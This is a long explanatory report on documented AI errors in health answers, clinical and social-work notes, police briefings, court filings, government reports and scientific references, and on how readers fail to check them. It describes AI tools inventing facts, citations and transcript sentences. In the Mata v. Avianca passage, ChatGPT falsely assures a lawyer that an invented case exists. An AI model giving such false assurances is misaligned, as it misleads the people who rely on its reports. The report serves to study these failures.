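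The chatbots may also have had an advantage because NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers studied how models handle false stories with little reliable coverage. Abu-Fadel reports that the models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest.

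## Errors in health answers and medical records

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave false or misleading answers to some medical questions. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) describes an answer that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend. These patients tend to lose weight, and the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK told the Guardian that someone who followed the advice might become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Another answer listed the smear test, which screens the cervix, as a test for vaginal cancer. A recent clear result might therefore falsely reassure a woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer.

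Two of the queries were about the normal range for liver blood tests and for liver function tests, and Google answered with lists of numbers. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*, the answers took no account of a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that seriously ill people could conclude that their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment, but they did not identify a patient who had done so.

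Google then stopped showing Overviews for those two queries. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, reworded versions such as "lft reference range" still produced them at first, but none appeared in checks hours after the Guardian reported this. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. It kept Overviews on cancer and mental health, telling the Guardian that they linked to well-known and reputable sources.

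Google did not comment on individual removals. It said its own clinicians had looked at the examples and judged much of the information to be "not inaccurate" and backed by good websites. Google's defence and the experts' complaint can both be right about the liver answers.

### How correct numbers can mislead a patient

A liver function test is a set of blood tests. One of them measures ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged. To set a normal range, a laboratory typically tests a group of healthy people and takes the middle 95% of their results. The range varies with the equipment and the group tested, so the one that applies to a patient is usually the one printed on their report.

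Suppose a woman has an ALT of 45 units per litre and an Overview gives the normal range as 7 to 55. She reads her result as normal, but the range may come from a hospital that calculated it for men. *ACG Clinical Guideline* (Kwo, Cohen and Lim, 2017) puts the upper limit for healthy people at 29 to 33 for men and 19 to 25 for women. Her result is almost twice the higher figure for women.

Age can cause the opposite mistake. Growing bones release ALP, another enzyme in the set, so a healthy teenager can have a level well above the adult range. The range also leaves out 5% of healthy adults by design. In a set of six tests with independent results, about a quarter of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95^6).

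A normal ALT result doesn't rule out liver disease, even when it is compared with the correct range. In advanced scarring, the liver may have few working cells left to leak ALT, so the level can look normal. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust told the Guardian that the Overviews failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. She also said the bold lists made it easy to miss that the numbers might not apply to the reader's test.

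Every number in this answer could match a reputable page, and the answer would then not count as a hallucination. It is dangerous because it leaves out context. Xu and colleagues found strong source support for health claims, but this is little reassurance here because their method would not detect such an omission. In the advice on pancreatic cancer, by contrast, the statement itself was wrong.

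### An audit of pregnancy and baby-care answers

The Guardian chose its examples because they were worrying, so they can't show how common such answers are. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They took questions about pregnancy and baby care from a public collection of real Bing searches and wrote positive, negative and neutral versions of some. On 8 and 9 April 2025, they submitted all 1,508 queries to Google from a New York address.

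Google showed an Overview for 84% of the queries, probably in part because all of them were full questions. It showed a featured snippet, a passage copied from a single web page, for about a third. It showed both for 322 questions, and the researchers compared the two by hand, once using the whole answers and once using only the text that Google highlights, which may be all that a hurried reader sees.

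| Overview and snippet disagree | Whole answers | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Numbers or times that do not match | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches, such as different conditions or levels of risk | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Any of these | 32.3% | 40.7% |

A third of the pairs were inconsistent, mostly because their numbers did not match. Only about six of the 322 pairs were outright contradictions. One was about whether pregnant women can eat feta, which can carry listeria. Listeria can cause miscarriage, so a wrong answer could be serious. Mismatched numbers can also matter if they concern a dose, but a disagreement about how long baby acne lasts is unlikely to hurt anyone.

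Hu and colleagues compared the two boxes with each other, not with medical guidance, so the 32.3% is not an error rate for AI Overviews. The snippet may have been wrong when the two disagreed, and both can be wrong even when they agree.

Only 11% of the Overviews and 7% of the snippets advised the reader to consult a health professional or mentioned it as an option. Many questions about babies don't need such advice, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which ones do. But the advice was still rare where one would most expect it, in answers to the reworded yes-or-no questions, many of which asked whether something was safe or unsafe. Between 13% and 21% of those Overviews clearly told readers to see a professional.

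Google has said that it tells people in AI Overviews when it is important to seek expert advice. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the warnings do not appear when users first see medical advice and are placed below the answer in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny either point. In a Brazilian survey cited by Hu and colleagues, 85% of pregnant women had searched Google for information about pregnancy, and only 42% said they checked what they found with their doctors.

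Some of the audit's results favour Google. The code of the results pages contained 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of these, 16% were largely irrelevant to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden Overviews also disagreed with the snippets far more often, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's filter was therefore removing some of the worst answers. Among the most frequently cited websites, 17% of the Overviews' links went to shops and social media, compared with 35% of the ordinary results.

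The researchers also found no clear evidence that Overviews tell people what they want to hear. They compared answers to 118 questions, each asked in three versions, such as whether juice is safe for infants, whether it is unsafe, and whether infants can have it. The tone of the question had no statistically significant effect on the tone of the answer (p = 0.08), though there could be an effect too small for this test to detect.

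Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports on a later test of the quality of chatbot answers. A fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The test did not track what patients did next.

### Good models, poor results for their users

A sound answer can also fail to help the person who asked. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

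The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

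The gap has several causes. Participants often left out details the model needed, as patients do when they don't know which symptoms matter. The models often mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and participants had trouble telling which to believe. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

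The loss in accuracy was about 60 percentage points for naming the condition and about 12 for deciding what to do. Deciding what to do matters more to a patient's safety, and the models on their own got it right only a little over half the time, so even perfect communication between patient and model would have left many decisions wrong.

The participants made bad decisions in the experiment, but no one was injured because they were acting out a written case. Someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to. The control group did no better, so the results don't show that chatbots led to worse decisions than people's usual methods would have.

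The three models date from 2024, and their successors are stronger. OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) grades answers in 5,000 health conversations using criteria that 262 doctors wrote. GPT-4o scored 32% and the newer o3 scored 60%. Doctors who tried to improve answers from OpenAI's April 2025 models could not raise the scores. This is good evidence that the models know more medicine and explain it better. But Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do, so a better HealthBench score can't by itself show that the gap has closed. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models.

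### Why documented injuries are rare

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) documents an injury to a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital paranoid, and doctors treated him for bromide poisoning.

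The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. The answer the man received may have referred to a use such as cleaning. If so, he drew the wrong conclusion from an answer that lacked context, as a reader of the liver-test ranges might.

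Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. A patient who skips an appointment because of a search result will probably appear in hospital records only as someone who sought care late. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare, though it is not evidence that harm is common. Cases in which a chatbot sent someone to a doctor in time also go unrecorded.

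Health charities have asked the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effect on patient safety. Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, made the request in an open letter to the Minister for AI, along with Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and others.

### AI notes in the clinic

An error in a medical record may reach every doctor who later treats the patient, and each has reason to believe it, whereas a wrong search answer reaches one reader, who can ignore it.

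AI scribes draft clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. Speech recognition first turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model then condenses the transcript into a note. Errors can enter at either step, and if the transcript is wrong, a faithful summary will be wrong too. The clinician is supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it.

Early evidence about the first step, transcription, came from tests of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe running it in 2023 on recorded speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, for instance by adding violence or a false association. Whisper invented more text for speakers with aphasia, whose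 speech has longer pauses. The recordings were not of medical consultations, and OpenAI has since changed the model.

But Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press in October 2024 that some 30,000 clinicians used a medical transcription tool from the company Nabla that was built on a version of Whisper. The tool deleted the original audio, which Nabla said was for data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript could check it only against memory.

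In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of the consultations. The researchers tested 18 combinations of prompts and methods, some of them experimental.

| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Measured as a share of | sentences in the notes | sentences in the transcripts |
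| Rate | 1.47% (191 of 12,999) | 3.45% (1,712 of 49,590) |
| Share of these that were major | 44% | 17% |

"Major" means that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. A rate of 1.47% comes to about one invented sentence for every two or three notes, and one major invention for every five or so. A smaller share of omissions were major, but there were so many more omissions that the major ones outnumbered the major inventions. The research team includes people from Tortus, which sells an AI scribe. The study's better prompts produced fewer errors than these averages. All the errors were in drafts that no clinician had corrected, so they show a risk and not harm to a patient.

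*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports modest benefits in a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors in California to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or no scribe. Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild patient safety event. This is reassuring about serious harm over two months, but the trial was too small to show much about rare disasters.

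AI scribes are being adopted faster than this evidence is growing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the UK Christian campaign group CARE, reports that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through the Accurx platform, though access doesn't mean use. The University of Oxford describes the evidence on how scribes affect the quality of care as limited. Its researchers plan to compare GPs' notes with AI notes of the same consultations, with patients among the reviewers. The comparison is needed because doctors' own notes also contain mistakes and omissions, so an error rate for the AI alone can't show whether records have become worse.

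### Case notes in social work

Social workers use similar tools to record visits and interviews. Parker (2025) notes in *Transcribing trust* that the tools spread quickly through the British public sector that year, and that newer models transcribe speech far more accurately than earlier ones. CARE reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, found 85 local authorities using the tools for social care.

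A case note can affect whether an older person gets help at home or how a council judges a parent. It often records how somebody described their own life, so a change of tone or emphasis can matter as much as a wrong fact. CARE reports that some official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Such a warning could prompt an unnecessary intervention or shape how the next social worker approaches the family. There is no documentation of what happened to the people these false entries described.

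The Ada Lovelace Institute's study, published in February 2026, relied on interviews, so it can show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Social workers welcomed the tools, and many said the tools saved time. Parker (2026), who works at the institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the time saved could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, provided that somebody reviews the output properly.

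The study found that social workers take full responsibility for what the AI tools produce, but that their views of the tools' reliability and of what a "human in the loop" should do "vary significantly", as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. One social worker may compare the draft closely with their memory of the visit, while another skims it for obvious mistakes. Both sign the record, so a signature shows who is responsible but not how carefully they checked. In experiments, doctors have accepted wrong advice from AI even when they had the training to reject it.

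Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for such errors. Yet their employers usually chose the tools. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute found employers were not fully reducing the risks and called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". A council that measures only the hours saved will count a note as a success even if the social worker only skimmed it.

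The tools can also make a record more complete. Joung, Nam and colleagues, in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, gave an AI scribe to four social workers in South Korea who visit older people at home. Over two weeks, the social workers reported that it worked efficiently and picked up information they had missed during interviews. Their notes help determine who is eligible for care, so a recovered detail could get someone help they would otherwise not receive. Four people's impressions are weak evidence, but the benefit is as hard for outsiders to detect as the harm, because nobody counts what handwritten notes leave out.

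## Errors that reached police, courts and government

Errors in a patient's notes or a social worker's file usually stay hidden because the records are confidential. Police briefings, court filings and government reports are more likely to become public, and outsiders have traced several invented facts from an AI tool to the document that relied on them.

### A football match that never took place

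On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel with no visiting supporters in the ground. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, in which the city council, the police and other bodies advise on safety at sports grounds, had recommended giving visiting fans no tickets. It relied mainly on West Midlands Police, who expected protests and feared violence by Maccabi's fans.

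In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos in a European game that day.

The error came after police had searched the national intelligence system that officers normally use to look up earlier games when planning for football matches. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the system held no information on Maccabi in the UK, although the club had played Chelsea. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs this was because there had been no incidents to record. The lack of incidents was useful evidence about the risk, and one MP asked why the police had not stopped there. Instead, the force's Intelligence Manager asked Microsoft Copilot when Maccabi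 had last played in the UK, according to a letter published by UK Parliament.

Several people could have caught the mistake. For a large operation, a gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders run the parts. The silver commander wrote the report, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed how well police forces work. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the silver commander's report.

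The report leaked to the media, and in late November the *Sunday Times* questioned its account of events in the Netherlands. On 1 December MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He said it came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them "We do not use AI" and blamed a Google search. When the committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. A Google search can produce an AI Overview, so this explanation did not rule out AI.

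Another member of the force had told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter of 12 January, writing that the error "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Co Pilot" (quoted in Birmingham Live, *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*). Carey reports in *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that Guildford offered a "profound apology" and said he had believed until the previous Friday that Google was the source.

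The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that Guildford did not mislead MPs intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But it criticises his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Senior officers who believed that their force did not use AI had little reason to check for AI errors.

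### Eight inaccuracies and a decision already made

The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report. The other seven concerned Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam in November 2024, when serious disorder broke out around a match against Ajax.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch police gave the figure as 1,200, and the force's own records had about 2,000 |
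| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted some individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
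| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer had hearing loss |

The error about the West Ham match was probably the least damaging of the eight, because an earlier visit is weak evidence that fans are dangerous. The claim about the river was much worse because it misrepresented a victim as a group of attackers.

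People made at least one of the errors without AI. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption" about the number needed over several days. But the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The committee did not say which claims, so it is not known how many of the eight errors came from Copilot.

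Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, affected both what the police told the group and how strongly they argued for the ban. The officer who spoke to Dutch commanders online on 1 October typed up his handwritten notes as an email and then threw them away, which made the account hard to check. The force also appeared not to have contacted police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently.

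The police had a better account from Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, who had visited Amsterdam after the disorder and sent them a report. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he told MPs that the force's intelligence did not match what he had learned in Amsterdam. Roberts had read Mann's report but did not use it in the risk assessment because he thought the force's conversation with Dutch police had superseded it.

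It is harder to say how much the false claims contributed to the ban. The group first advised it on 16 October, eight days before the meeting for which the police wrote the report, so the West Ham line in that report cannot explain the original decision. But on 10 October the gold commander had sent the group's chair a letter containing some of the false claims about Amsterdam, and the committee says some of the letter's information came from an AI search. Officers did not repeat these inaccuracies in their spoken briefing on 16 October, although Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind.

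The police also had real grounds for concern, because in early September they had received intelligence that some local people were talking about arming themselves before the match. With accurate evidence, the group might still have advised a ban, or it might have chosen to bring the fans in by escorted coach, as Mann had suggested. It had a second chance on 24 October, when it promised a "wholly fresh consideration", but it had the false report in front of it and the ban stayed in place. The committee criticised the group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

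The ban kept Maccabi's supporters out of the match and damaged the force's relationship with Birmingham's Jewish community, whom officers had failed to consult before recommending the ban. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, and he announced his retirement two days later. Wood (2026) reports in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that he left with almost £60,000.

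The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, opened an investigation in January and gave its latest update on 26 August 2026. It is investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to make sure the report received enough scrutiny. The watchdog has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

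### Court filings

Lawyers had run into the same problem more than two years earlier. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented court decisions, with quotations and docket numbers. Another lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief that cited these decisions without reading them. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions.

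Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the reply that it was in the main legal databases. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges credited with the invented opinions. He faulted the lawyers for not checking ChatGPT's output and for standing by the cases after others questioned them, but saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

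Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal addresses material that AI invented, usually citations but sometimes quotations or arguments. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and has grown since. Many entries concern people who represented themselves. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that the parties corrected without a ruling, so it does not count every AI error in court. Its growth also reflects how often judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented material.

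Five American cases from 2025 show how differently such errors can arise.

| Case | Tool | What it got wrong | Who should have checked | Who found it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Gemini | About 9 of 27 citations, including at least two to cases that don't exist | Lawyers at two firms | The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case | $31,100 |
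| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California | ChatGPT | 21 of 23 quotations from cases in one brief | The lawyer who filed it | The appeal court | $10,000 |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia | Not identified | Cases cited in a divorce order | The lawyer who drafted the order and the judge who signed it | The wife's side, on appeal | $2,500, and the appeal court cancelled the order |
| A securities case against CorMedix, New Jersey | ChatGPT | Quotations and outcomes of cases in a judge's opinion | Judge Julien Neals | A lawyer in the case | The judge withdrew the opinion |
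| A challenge to a Mississippi law on diversity programmes | Perplexity | Parties and quotations in a judge's order | Judge Henry Wingate | The state's lawyers | The judge replaced the order |

In *Lacey*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in the brief without knowing where the citations came from. The special master wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, before he looked them up and found that they did not exist. In *Noland*, the lawyer wrote his own drafts, asked ChatGPT to improve them and then used other AI programs to look for mistakes. The court declined to award the opposing lawyers their costs, partly because they had not noticed the invented quotations either.

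The last three cases are more serious because the false material went out in judges' orders, which people have to obey and other courts may cite. In Georgia, the trial judge had signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, which is a common practice. Neals and Wingate explained their errors in October 2025, after Senator Charles Grassley asked about them. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT against his rules, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both offices had a review process that might have caught the errors, but the judges said the drafts had gone out before it was done.

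Sullivan & Cromwell, a large law firm with plenty of staff to check its work, said that AI hallucinations had created errors in a court filing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of invented references in science, cites an April 2026 New York Times report on the firm's statement.

### Research tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers offer tools that search a library of real cases before answering, which should prevent what happened in *Mata*. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues later published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, tested such tools with about 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in more than 17% of their answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted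 Research in about a third, and GPT-4 without a legal library in 43%.

The publishers had advertised that their tools avoided or eliminated hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised hallucination-free citations. That promise can be true in a narrow sense if every link leads to a real case. But a lawyer who cites a real case for something the court never decided can still lose the argument, and the error is harder to notice because a search will find the case. Magesh and colleagues included questions with false premises and others chosen to be difficult, so the hallucination rates they measured were probably higher than in ordinary use.

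These products have changed a great deal since 2024. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared ChatGPT and three newer legal research products with human lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. This suggests progress, but the scores can't be used to update the earlier percentages because Vals AI used different questions and scoring, and neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw took part. The comparison with lawyers is useful because people who do their own research also get the law wrong, though they seldom invent a case.

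### Reports for governments

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

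Deloitte's staff should have checked the references, and the department that commissioned the report could have checked them too. In a corrected version in October, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed, which may be true, since authors often add references after they have reached their conclusions. But readers had been told the recommendations were based on evidence, and some of that evidence did not exist.

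A US government report on children's health had a similar problem in May 2025. As in the Deloitte case, the people responsible for the report missed the errors and outsiders found them after publication. Journalists at the news site NOTUS checked the references and found that at least seven of the cited studies did not exist. Some of the links contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves in text copied from it, which suggests that the tool was used but doesn't prove that it invented those seven studies. Officials blamed formatting and issued a corrected version.

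### Invented references in science

Single cases can't show how common such errors are. Researchers can measure them in scientific papers by checking whether the cited works exist. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for a journal. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds journal articles, mostly in medicine and biology.

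Their method had four steps:

- They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, which matched 95.1% of the references.
- They used a language model to remove references to things other than academic work and to correct titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched.
- They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
- They compared the share that still had no match with the share before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

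The last step matters because some references had no match even then, due to misprints or obscure publications. Zhao and colleagues count only the increase over that earlier level as hallucinated, so they estimate the total without identifying which references are fake. By August 2025 the estimated share of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trends continued to the end of the year, authors added 146,932 invented references to the four collections in 2025.

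That total depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly estimate for August. The researchers checked only a tenth of its papers, and the monthly figure is consistent with scaling that result up to the whole collection. This would be reasonable because the sample was random and large, but the researchers did not find all 146,932 references individually.

Nobody knows which tools the authors used. The evidence that language models caused the increase is indirect but fairly strong. The share was stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from the middle of 2024. It was also higher in subfields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The rise came mostly from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones. Papers in which at least half the references had no match increased much less. An author who spot-checks two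 or three references in a mostly real list will probably find only real ones.

Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to cite invented works. Beginners know the literature less well, so an unfamiliar title is less likely to make them suspicious. The invented references also tended to name already prominent researchers, and a reader who recognises the name may find the title easier to believe.

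Moderators and editors caught only some of the errors. Moderators at arXiv do not systematically check references, but the papers they rejected had a much higher rate of invented references, 2.2% in August 2025. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got through. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their publication in journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review.

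The estimate may undercount invented references. The method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors copy will count as real. This is already a concern, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. They checked only whether titles existed, not whether real papers supported the claims they were cited for. Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews and Magesh and colleagues' legal tests suggest that this second kind of error may also be common.

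The harm is mostly small and spread over many people. A reader wastes time looking for a paper that doesn't exist, and a researcher gets credit for work that nobody did. Some authors have faced more serious consequences. Zhao and colleagues cite the case of a University of Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references. They did not examine whether any invented reference changed a scientific result or a patient's treatment.

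### How an invented detail gets through

The details in these cases were all plausible because they had the form each document needed. The tools supplied a date and an opponent for a visiting club's last visit in a police report, case names and docket numbers for precedents in a legal brief, and authors and titles for references in a scientific paper. People usually take such precision as a sign that someone has looked the information up.

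Nobody then checked a source, although a list of West Ham's matches, a legal database or a library catalogue would have settled most of these questions in minutes. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Noland* did look for mistakes, but they did so by asking language models. A second answer from a model is not independent evidence that a case exists, particularly if it comes from the same model.

Next, the detail went into a document that carried a person's or an institution's authority, such as a police commander's report, a signed brief or a judge's order, and readers could no longer see the signs that it needed checking. Copilot's user knew that the West Ham match came from an AI tool, but the members of the Safety Advisory Group saw a statement by the police. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking, might explain why the first person believed the answer,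 but not why later readers did if they didn't know a machine was involved.

Those readers had good reason to assume that someone had already checked. Four people who each independently caught half of all errors would together miss only about 6% (0.5^4). But if the last three rely on the first, half of the errors will get through. The committee made a similar point about the Safety Advisory Group, whose members did not want to second-guess a partner organisation. That is usually sensible, since the group would not have time to recheck every statement from the police.

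The West Midlands errors also arose because officers had a conclusion to defend and were less critical of false claims that supported it. This may not apply to the other cases. Better checking of AI output would have removed the reference to the West Ham match and perhaps some of the claims about Amsterdam, but it would not have removed the claim about 5,000 officers or changed the decision to leave out Lord Mann's findings.

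These cases include only errors that somebody caught, and some errors are much easier to catch than others. Court filings are probably so common here because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes and a database to check against. The police report was examined only after a leak, a newspaper investigation and questions in Parliament. Inspectors then reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Few police reports about a football match get that much attention. An AI error in an internal memo, or one that misstates a real source, could easily go unnoticed. It is also unclear from these cases how often people catch an invented detail before sharing it, because those corrections leave no public record.

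## Whether readers and professional reviewers catch the errors

Once an AI tool shows a wrong answer, only the person reading it can catch the error. Google and the makers of AI assistants tell people to check the answers, and the links let them do so. Researchers can count how often people open those links, and can test what people do with a wrong answer by deliberately showing them one.

### How often people open the links

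The Pew Research Center recorded the web pages that 900 consenting American adults visited in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025). On Google results pages with an AI Overview, they clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an Overview (26% against 16%).

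People who don't click may already know the fact, ignore the Overview or look the matter up elsewhere, so a visit without a click isn't always a failure to check. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to find out which ones produced Overviews, and it counted only the first three links in each. But even if every click on a search page was an attempt to check the answer, people would have tried to check on only about 9% of visits.

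Overviews appear more often for long queries and full questions, and people who type those might click less anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) controlled for the query's wording and each person's habits in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, and the differences remained. They warn that browsing records still can't show that Overviews caused the change.

In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how Overviews affect clicks to outside websites. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every Overview and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search if they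 saw it and 0.61 times if they didn't. The share of these searches without any such click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it. The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them.

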